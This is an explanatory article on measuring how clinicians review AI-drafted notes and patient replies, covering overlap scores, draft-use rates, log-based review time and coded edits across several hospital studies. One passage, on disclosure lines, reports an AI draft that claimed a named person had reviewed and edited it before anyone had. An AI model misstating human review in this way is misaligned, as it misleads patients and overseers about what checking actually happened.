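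With the final version as the reference, the three reviewers score as follows:

| Reviewer | UC Davis formula | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-1 | Dose in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, corrected the dose | 91% | 91% | 91% | Right |
| B, rewrote in shorthand | 0% | 38% | 27% | Wrong |
| C, changed nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | Wrong |

B shares 3 words with the draft, out of 8 in the final version and 11 in the draft. Every formula ranks C above A, even though C has the wrong dose and A has the correct one.

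Because ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 ignore word order, moving a paragraph doesn't lower either score, which avoids one of the worst problems with edit distance. But some reversals of meaning don't lower them either. "Stop tacrolimus and continue prednisone" and "Stop prednisone and continue tacrolimus" contain the same five words, so both scores are 100%, even though replacing one instruction with the other would leave a patient on the wrong drug.

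Overlap scores are also easy to misread. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 pairs of draft and final notes from a trial at an Australian hospital. The median was 0.58 for a combined version of the score, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total length of the two texts. The paper describes this as 58% of the AI notes being used verbatim, and its abstract reports that clinicians accepted 58% of outputs without modification. The score supports neither statement, because the median could be 0.58 even if clinicians had edited all 21 notes.

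The paper includes an excerpt with a score of 0.624, slightly above the median. The AI draft of the plan listed a scheduled colonoscopy and advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. In the final version, the colonoscopy is gone and the patient is to continue a daily antibiotic until surgery. The score does not show that the treatment plan changed this much. Memon and colleagues also found lower scores in specialties such as endocrinology, where clinicians add history from the patient's older records. A low score there may reflect information missing from the scribe's audio rather than mistakes in its draft.

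### Overlap in replies to patients

Two texts on the same subject share some words even if neither writer has read the other, so an overlap score needs a baseline. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The study covered 919 replies that 100 clinicians at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands sent over 16 weeks in 2024. For each message, the clinician saw an AI draft in Dutch and chose to start from it or from a blank reply. In both cases, the researchers compared the draft with the message sent. They also split the replies begun from a draft by whether their overlap score, BLEU-1, reached 0.1.

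| How the reply began | Replies | Median ROUGE-1 | Median BLEU-1 | Median "words adjusted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the draft, BLEU-1 of 0.1 or more | 227 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 18% |
| From the draft, BLEU-1 below 0.1 | 302 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 51% |
| From a blank reply | 390 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 46% |

The blank replies' median ROUGE-1 of 0.16 is a baseline, roughly the overlap to expect when a clinician doesn't start from the draft. A score of 0.2 in another hospital would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had used the draft. The baseline may be a little high, because these clinicians saw the draft before they began writing and could have borrowed a phrase. It would also differ for clinical notes, which are longer and repeat more standard wording.

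Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the 0.86 as clinicians using 86% of the draft, which implies that the draft was the reference. The figure covers only 227 of the 529 replies that began from a draft, and the researchers selected those replies because their overlap was higher. It shows that clinicians who kept a draft tended to keep most of its words, but not how much of an opened draft typically survives.

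The middle row is hard to reconcile with the definitions. In that group, the median draft had 50 words and the median reply 37. If 58% of the draft's words survived, about 29 words were shared, and BLEU-1 should be around 0.55 even after the length penalty. Treating the final version as the reference gives about 0.43. Medians don't combine exactly, but both results are far above 0.01. The software may have scored sequences of up to four words, which is the default for BLEU in the toolkit the researchers used and gives very low values for short, reworded texts. The study describes these 302 replies as having less than a 10% match with the draft, but the typical match by ROUGE-1 was 58%. The number of drafts that clinicians discarded is therefore uncertain.

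The last column, "words adjusted", measures change in length, not editing. It is the difference between the draft's word count and the reply's, divided by the draft's. A clinician who deletes a 50-word draft and writes 50 different words has adjusted 0%. On the metformin line, A's corrected dose and C's untouched draft both score 0%, and B's shorthand scores 27%. This is also why replies begun from a blank page appear less "adjusted" than the 302 replies in the middle row.

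In the study's one published example, the added length had little to do with the clinical change. A patient who had caught norovirus, a stomach bug, needed to know when to send in a stool sample. The AI draft recommended waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. In English translation, the doctor's reply is about twice as long as the draft, and much of the extra text is sympathy, good wishes and an invitation to ask questions. The doctor also mentioned possible further tests, but changed the draft's own advice by only one word, from three weeks to four.

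## Counting drafts that are used or sent unedited

Counting documents is simpler than scoring their text. The draft use rate is the share of replies or notes that a professional starts from the AI draft. The unedited share is the share of AI drafts that the professional signs or sends unchanged. Each measure can vary several-fold depending on which drafts the denominator includes.

### From generated to sent

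An AI-drafted reply to a patient can go through four steps: the model generates it, the EHR shows it to a clinician who opens the message, the clinician chooses it as a starting point, and the clinician sends it unchanged. Reports often combine these steps, although drafts drop out at each one.

Suppose a clinic's software generates 1,000 drafts in a month. Clinicians answer 200 of the messages, start 40 of those replies from the draft, and send 10 of the 40 unedited.

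| Divided by | Draft use rate | Unedited share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drafts generated | 4% | 1% |
| 200 messages answered | 20% | 5% |
| 40 replies begun from the draft | n/a | 25% |

All of these percentages are correct. The 25% is the most useful for studying review because it describes what clinicians do once they have opened a draft. The 5% is the share of the clinic's replies that are unedited AI text. The 1% is low mostly because its denominator includes the 800 messages that nobody answered.

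The denominator can also change without any change in how clinicians behave. If the clinic's software stopped drafting replies to messages that need none, it would generate 200 drafts instead of 1,000. The share of generated drafts sent unedited would rise from 1% to 5%, although clinicians sent the same 10 drafts.

### Stanford, UCHealth and NYU Langone

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reported one of the first live trials, with 162 clinicians at Stanford over five weeks in summer 2023. The EHR showed the patient's message beside a draft by GPT-4, and clinicians could start with the draft, start a blank reply or use the ordinary reply button. The draft use rate was 20%, calculated by dividing clicks on "start with draft" by the number of replies that clinicians began when a draft was available, so unanswered messages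 didn't count.

That 20% is the average of the clinicians' individual rates, which gives someone who answered three messages the same weight as someone who answered 300. The average clinician used 8.6 of 59.4 available drafts, so the rate for all replies together was about 14%. The gap was wider for gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice staff. Their individual rates averaged 24%, but together they used about 9% of the drafts available to them. Ten gastroenterology nurses accounted for roughly a third of all the drafts used in the trial.

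A quarter of the replies at Stanford had no draft, mainly because the system skipped messages that had attachments, were not in English or came from someone writing on the patient's behalf. Including those replies, clinicians began about 11% of replies from a draft. A reader could therefore quote 20%, 14% or 11% for the same five weeks. Garcia and colleagues did not report how many drafts clinicians sent unedited.

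At UCHealth, a health system in Colorado, GPT-4 wrote 21,323 drafts for nine clinics between September 2023 and March 2024. Staff used 2,596 of them, or 12%, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). The paper does not define "used", and it divides by every draft generated, including any for messages that staff never answered. The 12% may therefore represent more uptake than Stanford's 14%. If staff had answered only half of the messages, they would have used drafts for about 24% of their replies. The paper does not report the share of drafts sent unedited either. Its closest measure is a survey question, in which 5 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians agreed that drafts rarely needed significant edits.

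*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) measures draft use at NYU Langone from audit logs, the time-stamped records of what each user does in the EHR. It covers 75 healthcare professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts overall, and the rate rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined its prompts, the written instructions to the model. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response.

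NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that healthcare professionals clicked "Start with Draft" in 19.4% of cases where a draft was shown. Those cases are probably replies rather than all messages. Only 20% of messages drew a response, so 19.4% of all messages would mean that nearly every reply began from a draft, yet the study describes use as low. If the denominator is replies, the professionals used about 4% of all the drafts generated (0.194 × 0.20). NYU's headline figures do not include the share of drafts sent unedited.

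Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found three live studies that reported use rates and concluded that average use was no higher than 20%. Two of the three, the Stanford and UCHealth studies, have different denominators, so the 20% ceiling combines rates that are not comparable.

### A count of unedited replies at UW Health

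The third study in that group did measure unedited sending. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed 27 physicians at UW Health in Wisconsin from April to December 2023. They counted a draft as used if the physician saw it and sent it to the patient, with or without edits. They also compared each draft with the final message by Damerau-Levenshtein distance, a form of edit distance that counts swapping two neighbouring characters as one edit. They converted the distance to a similarity score from 0 to 1 and sorted the drafts into bands.

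| Similarity to the message sent | Drafts | Share of 7,605 generated | Share of 1,327 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (above 0.9999) | 18 | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Nearly identical (0.975 or more) | 184 | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| Similar (0.6666 or more) | 502 | 6.6% | 37.8% |
| Different (below 0.6666) | 623 | 8.2% | 46.9% |
| Not used | 6,278 | 82.6% | n/a |

The paper puts "different" and "not used" into one category of 6,901 drafts. If no unused draft happened to resemble the reply, subtracting the 6,278 that physicians didn't use leaves 623 that they used but changed heavily. Those 623 are almost half of the drafts physicians used, and the study's bands don't separate them from unused drafts.

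Afshar and colleagues report that physicians left 2.6% of drafts identical or nearly identical. Hu and colleagues repeat the figure as the share of drafts used with little or no editing. Most of the other 97% were never used, so the figure doesn't show that 97% of drafts needed substantial editing. Among the drafts that physicians used, 15% were sent identical or nearly identical. Only 1.4% were exactly the same, which is consistent with the review of secure messaging by Guo and colleagues.

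Drafts in the "nearly identical" band may also contain important changes. In a 500-character reply, the band allows up to 12 changed characters, more than enough to correct a dose. Adding a 30-character signature to an otherwise untouched 500-character draft would move it down to the "similar" band.

### Who the users are

The UW Health study also shows that draft use is a poor measure of draft quality. Partway through, the researchers replaced the original prompt with one they had tested more systematically. The share of drafts that physicians marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%, but the share they used also fell, from 20% to 15%. Afshar and colleagues suggest that physicians may have formed an early opinion of the drafts and kept it. Then 17 nurses joined and users received more training, and the share of drafts used rose to 35.8% (920 of 2,573). The researchers did not separate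 the effect of adding nurses from that of the training.

Other sites report similar differences between roles. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) reports an average rate of 38% among 323 pilot users in 13 specialties. Clinicians used 43% of drafts and scheduling staff used 33%. At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care had the highest rate of any group, 44%, and nurses in the same clinics had the lowest, 11%, though there were only eight pharmacists and four nurses. A hospital that adds a new group of staff to its pilot can expect its overall rate to change even if the software stays the same.

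A much larger study from 2026 shows why access to drafts and use of drafts should be counted separately. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an analysis of 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians at Columbia University Irving Medical Center, which introduced a drafting tool in December 2024. The tool's introduction was associated with an 8.6% longer wait for a reply, but when clinicians used a draft, the wait was 29.5% shorter. Clinicians may use drafts mostly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the second figure is weak evidence that drafts save time. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) appears to cover the same study, but its headline includes the faster replies and not the overall slowdown.

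### How the interface affects the count

If a clinician clicks "start with draft", the reply counts as begun from the draft even if they then delete every word. A clinician who reads the draft, starts a blank reply and borrows the draft's main point counts as a non-user. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues thought some clinicians at Groningen might have clicked on the draft by accident when they wanted a blank page, which was one reason they checked how much of the draft's text remained.

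Clinicians at Groningen began 58% of their replies from the draft, far more than at Stanford or NYU Langone. They had all completed a compulsory online course, and their screen offered a choice between the draft and a blank reply. Stanford and NYU had the usual reply button as a third option, so clinicians who replied out of habit could bypass the draft without deciding against it. This may account for part of the difference, but no study has tested it. Rates also varied within Groningen, from all 27 replies in orthopaedics to 21% of 70 in oncology, although every department had the same prompts. Different kinds of patient message could explain some of that variation.

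Groningen also required clinicians to open a draft as a reply before sending it, so that somebody would review it. Clinicians could still send the draft unedited, but every unedited reply also counted as one started from the draft. In a system with a one-click send button, unedited replies might never be counted as "started", and dividing the number of unedited replies by the number started would give a meaningless result.

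Signatures and disclosure lines complicate any test of whether a draft and the sent message are identical. Every AI-drafted reply that UCHealth sends includes the words "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by the staff member's name. If the software adds such a line after it stores the draft, no final message will match its draft, and the unedited share will be zero. If the line is already in the stored draft, an untouched reply will match, but the patient will read that somebody edited it. In one such draft, shown in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, from the University of California, San Diego, the model ended with a signature and a statement that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, before anyone had done so.

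Small automatic or routine additions could also explain why UW Health had ten times as many nearly identical drafts as identical ones, although Afshar and colleagues don't describe the changes. The simplest remedy is to remove signatures, disclosure lines and spacing differences from both texts before comparing them, and to publish the list of what the software removes.

For clinical notes, the unedited share also depends on what counts as one document. Ambient scribes often draft the history, the examination and the plan as separate sections. If a doctor inserts two of these word for word and writes the third by hand, the unedited share is two thirds of the sections drafted, 100% of the sections inserted, or zero if the hospital counts whole notes. Counting whole notes gives lower figures. If doctors left each section of a four-section note untouched 70% of the time, and edits to each section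 were independent, only 24% of notes would be entirely untouched (0.7⁴). But a doctor who edits one section may be more likely to edit the next, so the real figure would probably be higher. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited. This is a share of whole notes, so it is not comparable with a share of sections.

Moving the text into the record can create edits too. *For the record* cites a comparison of scribes in which most products required the clinician to copy and paste the draft into the EHR. Pasting can change line breaks and headings, and if a clinician pastes only part of the draft, no click records which part. In the interviews at Irvine, Guo and colleagues heard that poor integration with the EHR affected how much clinicians had to restructure a draft. A vendor could therefore raise its share of unedited drafts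 by improving the layout, without making the notes more accurate.

### Adoption, sudden changes and monitoring both ends

These counts show well whether people have taken up a tool. A rate of 4% after six months of training is a clear sign that staff don't find the drafts useful, whatever the reason. The counts are also easy enough to calculate every week, so they can reveal sudden changes. If the unedited share doubles the week after a software update, somebody should find out whether the drafts improved, the interface changed or staff stopped checking.

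In small clinics, the share of replies sent unedited will swing widely by chance. With 10 unedited replies out of 40, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 14% to 40%, so a rise from 25% to 35% the following month would be weak evidence of a real change. A hospital-wide count is steadier but can hide a change in one department, so it helps to track the larger departments separately and keep the mix of users constant when comparing months.

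A yes-or-no count doesn't measure the size or importance of edits. Reviewers A and B in the metformin example both count as editing the draft, although only A corrected the dose. The type of edit also affects the work involved. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports on a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital with many scheduling edits might reduce them by giving the model access to the appointment calendar, but it couldn't tell from the unedited share that scheduling was the problem.

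Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, argue for tracking both heavily edited and unedited drafts. They name two risks: unreliability, when a draft needs heavy editing and so adds to the clinician's work, and irresponsibility, when poor AI text reaches the patient unedited. A hospital that tracks only heavy editing will miss the second risk.

Their experiments suggest that an untouched draft is rarely what the clinician would have written. They compared AI drafts with replies that paid clinicians had written to the same patient messages. For three small open models with minimal instructions, a clinician aiming for the expert reply would have kept about 7% of the draft's content, and the draft would have covered about 26% of what the expert said. Larger models may do better, and a clinician can reasonably accept a reply they would have worded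 differently. Still, replies sent unedited are worth checking, because the clinician has accepted what the model included and what it left out.

A hospital could read a random sample from each end and compare each one with the patient's message and chart. UW Health had only 18 replies identical to the draft in about eight months, few enough to read them all. The sample should also include lightly edited replies, which can also retain errors from the draft.

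## Review time and keystrokes from system logs

A draft-final pair can't show whether Reviewer C read the metformin line and missed the wrong dose or never read it. The EHR's audit log can sometimes help, because it records when C opened and signed the draft. If only a few seconds passed, C can't have read a long note, but a gap of several minutes is much weaker evidence of what C did.

### From time stamps to minutes

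Measuring time from a log requires converting its time stamps into durations. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022), a review of 102 studies based on such logs, describes two decisions this involves. The first is which task an action belongs to, since a doctor who opens a laboratory result may be studying the chart or answering a patient's message. The second is how to treat gaps, since a doctor may have been reading or may have left the room if the log shows nothing for three minutes.

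Measures of active time usually exclude any gap in activity longer than a set threshold, but the thresholds vary widely. Epic, a large US maker of EHRs, stops counting after 5 seconds without a keystroke, click or mouse movement, according to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*. Its competitor Cerner counts time as active if logged actions are less than 45 seconds apart, or if a minute contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers working from raw logs have used limits from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Of the 58 studies in the review that reported active time, 24 didn't define it.

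A 5-second inactivity limit suits typing much better than reviewing, because people can read without typing or moving the mouse. A doctor who reads a draft this way for 70 seconds might be credited with only 5. Rule and colleagues reviewed 102 studies, of which 17 warned of undercounting and only 8 reported any validation of their measures.

Time stamps in system logs seem fairly accurate. *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared log times with direct observation of 101 clinic visits and found median differences well under a minute. That is accurate enough for following a patient through a clinic, but it doesn't show that logs measure reading time accurately. An error of 20 seconds would matter a great deal in a 30-second review.

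### Where the clock starts and stops

In their study of message replies at Groningen, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured the time between fixed start and stop points, including any idle time. Read-to-action time runs from the clinician's last opening of the message to the click that begins a reply. Drafting time runs from that click to sending, and total time covers both. To remove interruptions, they dropped messages with more than 10 minutes of read-to-action time (4%) or more than 6 minutes of drafting time (4%), which may have excluded some slow, careful replies.

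A trial at the University of Freiburg's eye clinic in Germany used a narrower measure. Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, studied a tool that suggests up to a sentence or two as the doctor types the conclusion of a discharge letter. Their active-editing time runs from when the doctor clicks into the text editor to the last keystroke before the doctor leaves it. This excludes a phone call after the typing, but also a final read-through of the finished letter, which is when many doctors would check it. A call in the middle of the typing still counts if the doctor stays in the editor and then resumes typing.

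Two other 2026 studies measured review time differently. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, Sanmark (2026) studied an ambient scribe used by the Swedish healthcare provider Capio. Sanmark measured the time from the first edit to the last, including idle time, and dropped notes where this exceeded 3 hours as artefacts. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 14 emergency departments of the US health system Inova. They measured the time from the first keystroke or cursor placement in the draft to the signature, minus any idle spell longer than 60 seconds. They replaced the longest 1% of times with the value at the 99th percentile, a method called winsorising.

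Suppose that a doctor opens a draft and reads for 40 seconds without touching the mouse. The doctor then clicks into the text, reads for 10 more seconds, types for 10, rereads the result for 30 and signs. The review lasted 90 seconds, and each rule would record it differently:

| Rule | What it counts | Time recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues, total time | Opening to sending | 90 s |
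| Kashiouris and colleagues | First click in the text to signature | 50 s |
| Heilmeyer and colleagues | First click in the text to last keystroke | 20 s |
| Epic's active time | Activity with gaps under 5 s | 10 to 25 s |
| Sanmark | First edit to last edit | 10 s |

(Epic's figure depends on whether the 5 seconds before the clock stops are included.)

Timing that starts at the first edit can't measure reviews that end without one, and those are the reviews a hospital most needs to know about. At Capio, 138,196 of 376,596 notes had no recorded edit, and Sanmark left them out of the main analysis. The data didn't show whether clinicians accepted these notes unchanged, edited them later in the EHR or discarded them. For the edited notes, the median time was 93 seconds, and the mean was higher, at 226 seconds, because a few notes stayed open for hours. Counting the unedited notes as zero lowered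 the median to about 20 seconds.

Kashiouris and colleagues excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, which they considered implausible. Zero is implausible for a typed note, but it is the correct value under their definition when a clinician signs an AI draft without clicking in it. The exclusion may therefore have removed some of the quickest approvals.

### Replies at Groningen and San Diego

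At Groningen, clinicians who began from the draft spent longer reading before they started the reply. The table gives median times in seconds, and the medians of the two stages don't add up to the median total. The overlap groups come from the study's comparison of draft and sent text.

| How the reply began | Read-to-action | Drafting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank reply | 34 | 88 | 157 |
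| From the draft, higher overlap | 53 | 74 | 153 |
| From the draft, lower overlap | 54 | 100 | 171 |

The 4-second difference in total time between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Clinicians who kept much of the draft saved some time writing but spent about that much extra time reading. The third row contains more than half of the replies begun from a draft. With those included, there is no sign that drafts saved time, and they may have added a little.

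The additional 19 seconds of reading is close to the time needed to read the draft once. The median draft in the higher-overlap group had 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. But the time before clicking hardly varied with the draft's length. It was 56 seconds for the shortest replies, whose median draft had 34 words, and 55 seconds for the longest, whose median draft had 100. Reading 66 more words should add about 16 seconds. The evidence is weak because each of these groups had fewer than 60 replies, but it suggests that clinicians either skimmed the longer drafts or read part of them after the click, when their time was logged as drafting.

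The study was observational, and clinicians chose which replies to start from the draft. They saw the draft even when they didn't start from it, so the 34 seconds in the first row doesn't measure how long they would have taken without one.

An earlier study at the University of California, San Diego, had a stronger design. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) used data from 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and also compared them with 70 colleagues who received no drafts. They counted all 10,679 replies, whether or not the physician used a draft, so physicians' choices about which messages to use drafts for couldn't bias the result.

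Access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). The time spent replying did not change significantly, and replies became 17.9% longer. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that the additional reading might reflect effort spent checking drafts for invented content. But in the group that received drafts first, median reading time rose by only 5 seconds, from 26 to 31, and this had to cover both the patient's message and the draft. Two drafts printed in the paper have 103 and 160 words, which would take about 26 and 40 seconds to read alone. These drafts may be longer than most, and physicians could have continued reading after they began the reply. Still, 5 more seconds before beginning a reply leaves little time for careful checking.

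### Fewer keystrokes, same editing time

Logs can also count typed characters. At Inova, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note than per conventional note and spent 22 seconds less on editing. Neither figure is adjusted for differences between clinicians or patients. Kashiouris and colleagues also compared each of 164 clinicians' AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's conventional notes. The median difference in active editing time was 10 seconds more with AI, with a confidence interval from 1 minute less to about 1.5 minutes more. This comparison removes differences between fast and slow clinicians, but the clinicians chose which visits to record.

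Typing 722 characters takes roughly two and a half minutes at 52 words a minute, the average speed assumed in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*. Checking the draft may have used up the time saved on typing, and the Inova researchers argue that scribes replace some writing with supervision. A more mundane explanation is that the definition of editing time excluded the first composition of a conventional note, so the measure could not show any typing saved at that stage.

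*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, another emergency department study, measured documentation time more broadly and did find a saving. Documentation took 72.6 seconds less per patient during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it. This is compatible with the previous study's result, since a scribe can shorten documentation as a whole without shortening its last stage.

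Keystrokes are a poor guide to how much text a person has contributed or checked. Dictated corrections need hardly any, and at Freiburg a doctor could accept a whole suggested sentence with one key. Heilmeyer and colleagues measured output in words per minute, which rose from 39.5 to 46.7 among 11 doctors who kept using the tool and from 41.8 to 44.4 among 16 who didn't. The doctors chose whether to keep using it, and those who did started out slower, so they had more room to improve. The rate also goes up whenever the software supplies words the doctor would otherwise have typed. The researchers warn that a higher rate isn't evidence of less time per letter.

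The Freiburg study had an outside check, because senior physicians reviewed every letter and returned those that needed changes. The average number of review rounds fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others, and the two changes did not differ significantly. This is mildly reassuring, but review rounds are an imperfect measure of accuracy, since a senior physician can return a letter over its style or approve one with a wrong dose. At Inova, nobody assessed whether the notes were accurate.

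### A lower bound on reading time

Time data are most useful for finding reviews that were too short. At an ordinary adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 280-word note takes about 70 seconds to read. If a doctor opens the note for the first time and signs it 10 seconds later, reading all of it would have required 1,680 words a minute, so the doctor probably didn't read it in full before signing.

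Doctors can skim notes. *Reading and skimming clinical information* (Soltan, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) reports an eye-tracking study of 28 medical students reading short clinical cases. They averaged 202 words a minute when told to read carefully and 471 when told to skim. At those speeds, the 280-word note takes 83 and 36 seconds. A student two standard deviations faster than the average skimmer would need 19 seconds, so skimming doesn't explain a signature after 10 seconds. It could easily explain one after 30 seconds, and experienced doctors may be faster than students.

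But skimming is probably a weak check. In another of the study's experiments, 20 students read medical statements, some of which were false. Careful readers spent 2.1 seconds rereading false statements and 1.7 seconds rereading true ones. Skimmers spent about half a second rereading either kind, with no significant difference. Soltan and colleagues didn't ask the students to find errors, so this evidence is indirect, but a reader who doesn't slow down at a false statement probably hasn't noticed the error.

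A more serious problem for the test is that a doctor may read the draft on a phone in the examination room and sign it at a desk an hour later. Groningen's clock starts when the draft is last opened, so it would miss the first reading. Adding up all the time that doctor had the draft open, on any device, would fix this.

Remembering the visit well also helps doctors check a draft faster, because they don't need to look things up, but they still have to read the draft. Familiar text better explains a fast review. If 150 of the 280 words come from the doctor's own template, only 130 are new, and those take about 33 seconds to read. The test should therefore count only new words.

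The elapsed time between opening a document and signing it includes any time the reviewer spends away from the screen, so it can hide a hasty review but can't make a careful one look hasty. Epic's active time, unlike elapsed time, can make a careful review look hasty. A hospital that used it to identify hasty reviews would wrongly flag careful reviewers who read without moving the mouse.

After these corrections, the test can still identify notes that were open for less time than even a fast reader would need to skim the new text, which comparing the draft with the final version can't do. If an unedited note fails the test, the lack of edits is no evidence that the draft was right. Edited notes can fail too. For example, Reviewer A might have gone straight to the plan, corrected the metformin dose in 10 seconds and never looked at the allergies.

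A long interval doesn't show that the reviewer checked the note well. If C's note was open for four minutes, C may have read every line and overlooked the dose, or may have been talking to a nurse. Equipment also affects the interval. At Capio, edits on a phone took about twice as long as on a desktop computer. None of these studies tested whether longer reviews caught more errors.

Changes over time within one system are easier to interpret because the definition stays the same. A steady fall in review time would be a reason to check whether doctors had stopped reading closely. Sanmark found that the median editing time barely changed, from 84.0 seconds in clinicians' first two months to 84.5 afterwards, and that the share of notes without edits also stayed about the same.

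The Capio scribe makes clinicians wait through a mandatory review period before they can transfer a note to the medical record. The wait may discourage careless approval, but it also makes logged review time less informative, because a clinician who reads the draft and one who doesn't can show the same interval.

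## Classifying clinical edits by hand

To find out what clinicians change, researchers can read the edits one at a time and sort them into categories. This method, called content analysis, identifies the subject of each edit, which edit distances and time stamps cannot do. Guo and colleagues used it on 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine.

### From 200 notes to 713 edit units

The researchers began with every draft-final pair the hospital recorded between late September 2024 and early August 2025, while clinicians piloted scribes from two vendors. They sampled notes roughly in proportion to each specialty's share of the total, but took at least two from every specialty with two or more, so small specialties are somewhat over-represented. They included only notes that a clinician had edited. The sample covered 73 clinicians and 33 specialties. Of its 314 note sections, 149 were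 histories of the present illness and 135 were assessments and plans, in which a doctor gives the diagnosis and next steps.

Single words are hard to classify out of context, since a change from "left" to "right" could concern a knee or an ear. The researchers therefore grouped the 1,804 changes that their diff software found into 713 edit units, which are stretches of text that a coder treats as one edit. In this study, each unit was the smallest run of whole sentences that contained a change and any adjoining changes. Units contained an average of 2.5 changes.

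Two researchers then drafted a codebook of labels, or codes, with definitions and examples. They had stopped finding new kinds of edit after about 70 notes. Eight coders tried the codebook on the same set of units, compared their answers and revised the definitions. They then coded separately, without knowing which vendor's scribe had written a draft. Coders answered yes or no for each code, so one unit could receive several codes. The team measured how well the coders agreed and settled disagreements by discussion.

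### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, especially on a code that both of them rarely use. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the code at random, at the rate they actually use it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

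Suppose that two coders decide whether each of 100 edit units involves medication:

| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: yes** | 21 | 9 |
| **Coder 1: no** | 9 | 61 |

The two coders agree on 82 of the 100 units, so pₒ is 0.82. Each coder says yes to 30% of the units. By chance, both would say yes 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.57.

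The coders at Irvine had a kappa of 0.568, almost the same as in the example. In the example, at least one coder saw a medication edit in 39 units, but both saw one in only 21. Two coders with a kappa of 0.57 can therefore agree on only about half of the units that either of them counts.

The Irvine figure is an average over the 28 possible pairs of coders and all 11 codes. Each code has equal weight, so one that applied to 22 units counts as much as one that applied to 285. Kappa can be low for a rare code even if the coders almost always agree. If two coders each mark 4 of 100 units and only 2 of those are the same, they agree on 96 units, but kappa is only 0.48. The average therefore doesn't show how reliable the common codes were.

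Guo and colleagues call their agreement moderate, following a widely used convention. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, which labels anything from 0.40 to 0.59 as weak. Both sets of labels are somewhat arbitrary. Another team using the same codebook could get noticeably different counts, so a gap of a few percentage points between two codes means little.

### What the Irvine coders found

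| Code | Example of an edit | Units | Share of 713 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, procedure or lab order | Deleted "EEG not done" | 285 | 40.0% |
| Symptom | "Cramping" to "Cramping at night" | 216 | 30.3% |
| Medication | "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" | 195 | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" | 185 | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | Added an earlier visit to a kidney specialist | 135 | 18.9% |
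| Social context | Added "lives with spouse" | 127 | 17.8% |
| Name or demographics | Corrected a misspelled name | 63 | 8.8% |
| Lay or technical term | "pain" to "myalgia" | 51 | 7.2% |
| Abbreviation | "right arm" to "R arm" | 32 | 4.5% |
| Certainty | "due to" to "likely due to" | 29 | 4.1% |
| Empathy or politeness | Added "It was a pleasure to see" the patient | 22 | 3.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each unit received 1.9 codes on average. The researchers group the first seven codes as clinical content, the next two as terminology (11.6% together) and the last two as language and style (7.2%). They conclude that clinicians mostly revise clinical details and edit terminology or style less often.

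The codebook may account for part of this result. It has no codes for reformatting, reordering text, correcting grammar or cutting repetition, although clinicians often reorganised and condensed the drafts. If a doctor deletes a second paragraph about the same drug, the edit fits the medication code but no style code. Moving the certainty edits to the clinical group, as Jeong and colleagues do, would leave only the 22 units (3.1%) of empathy or politeness in the style group.

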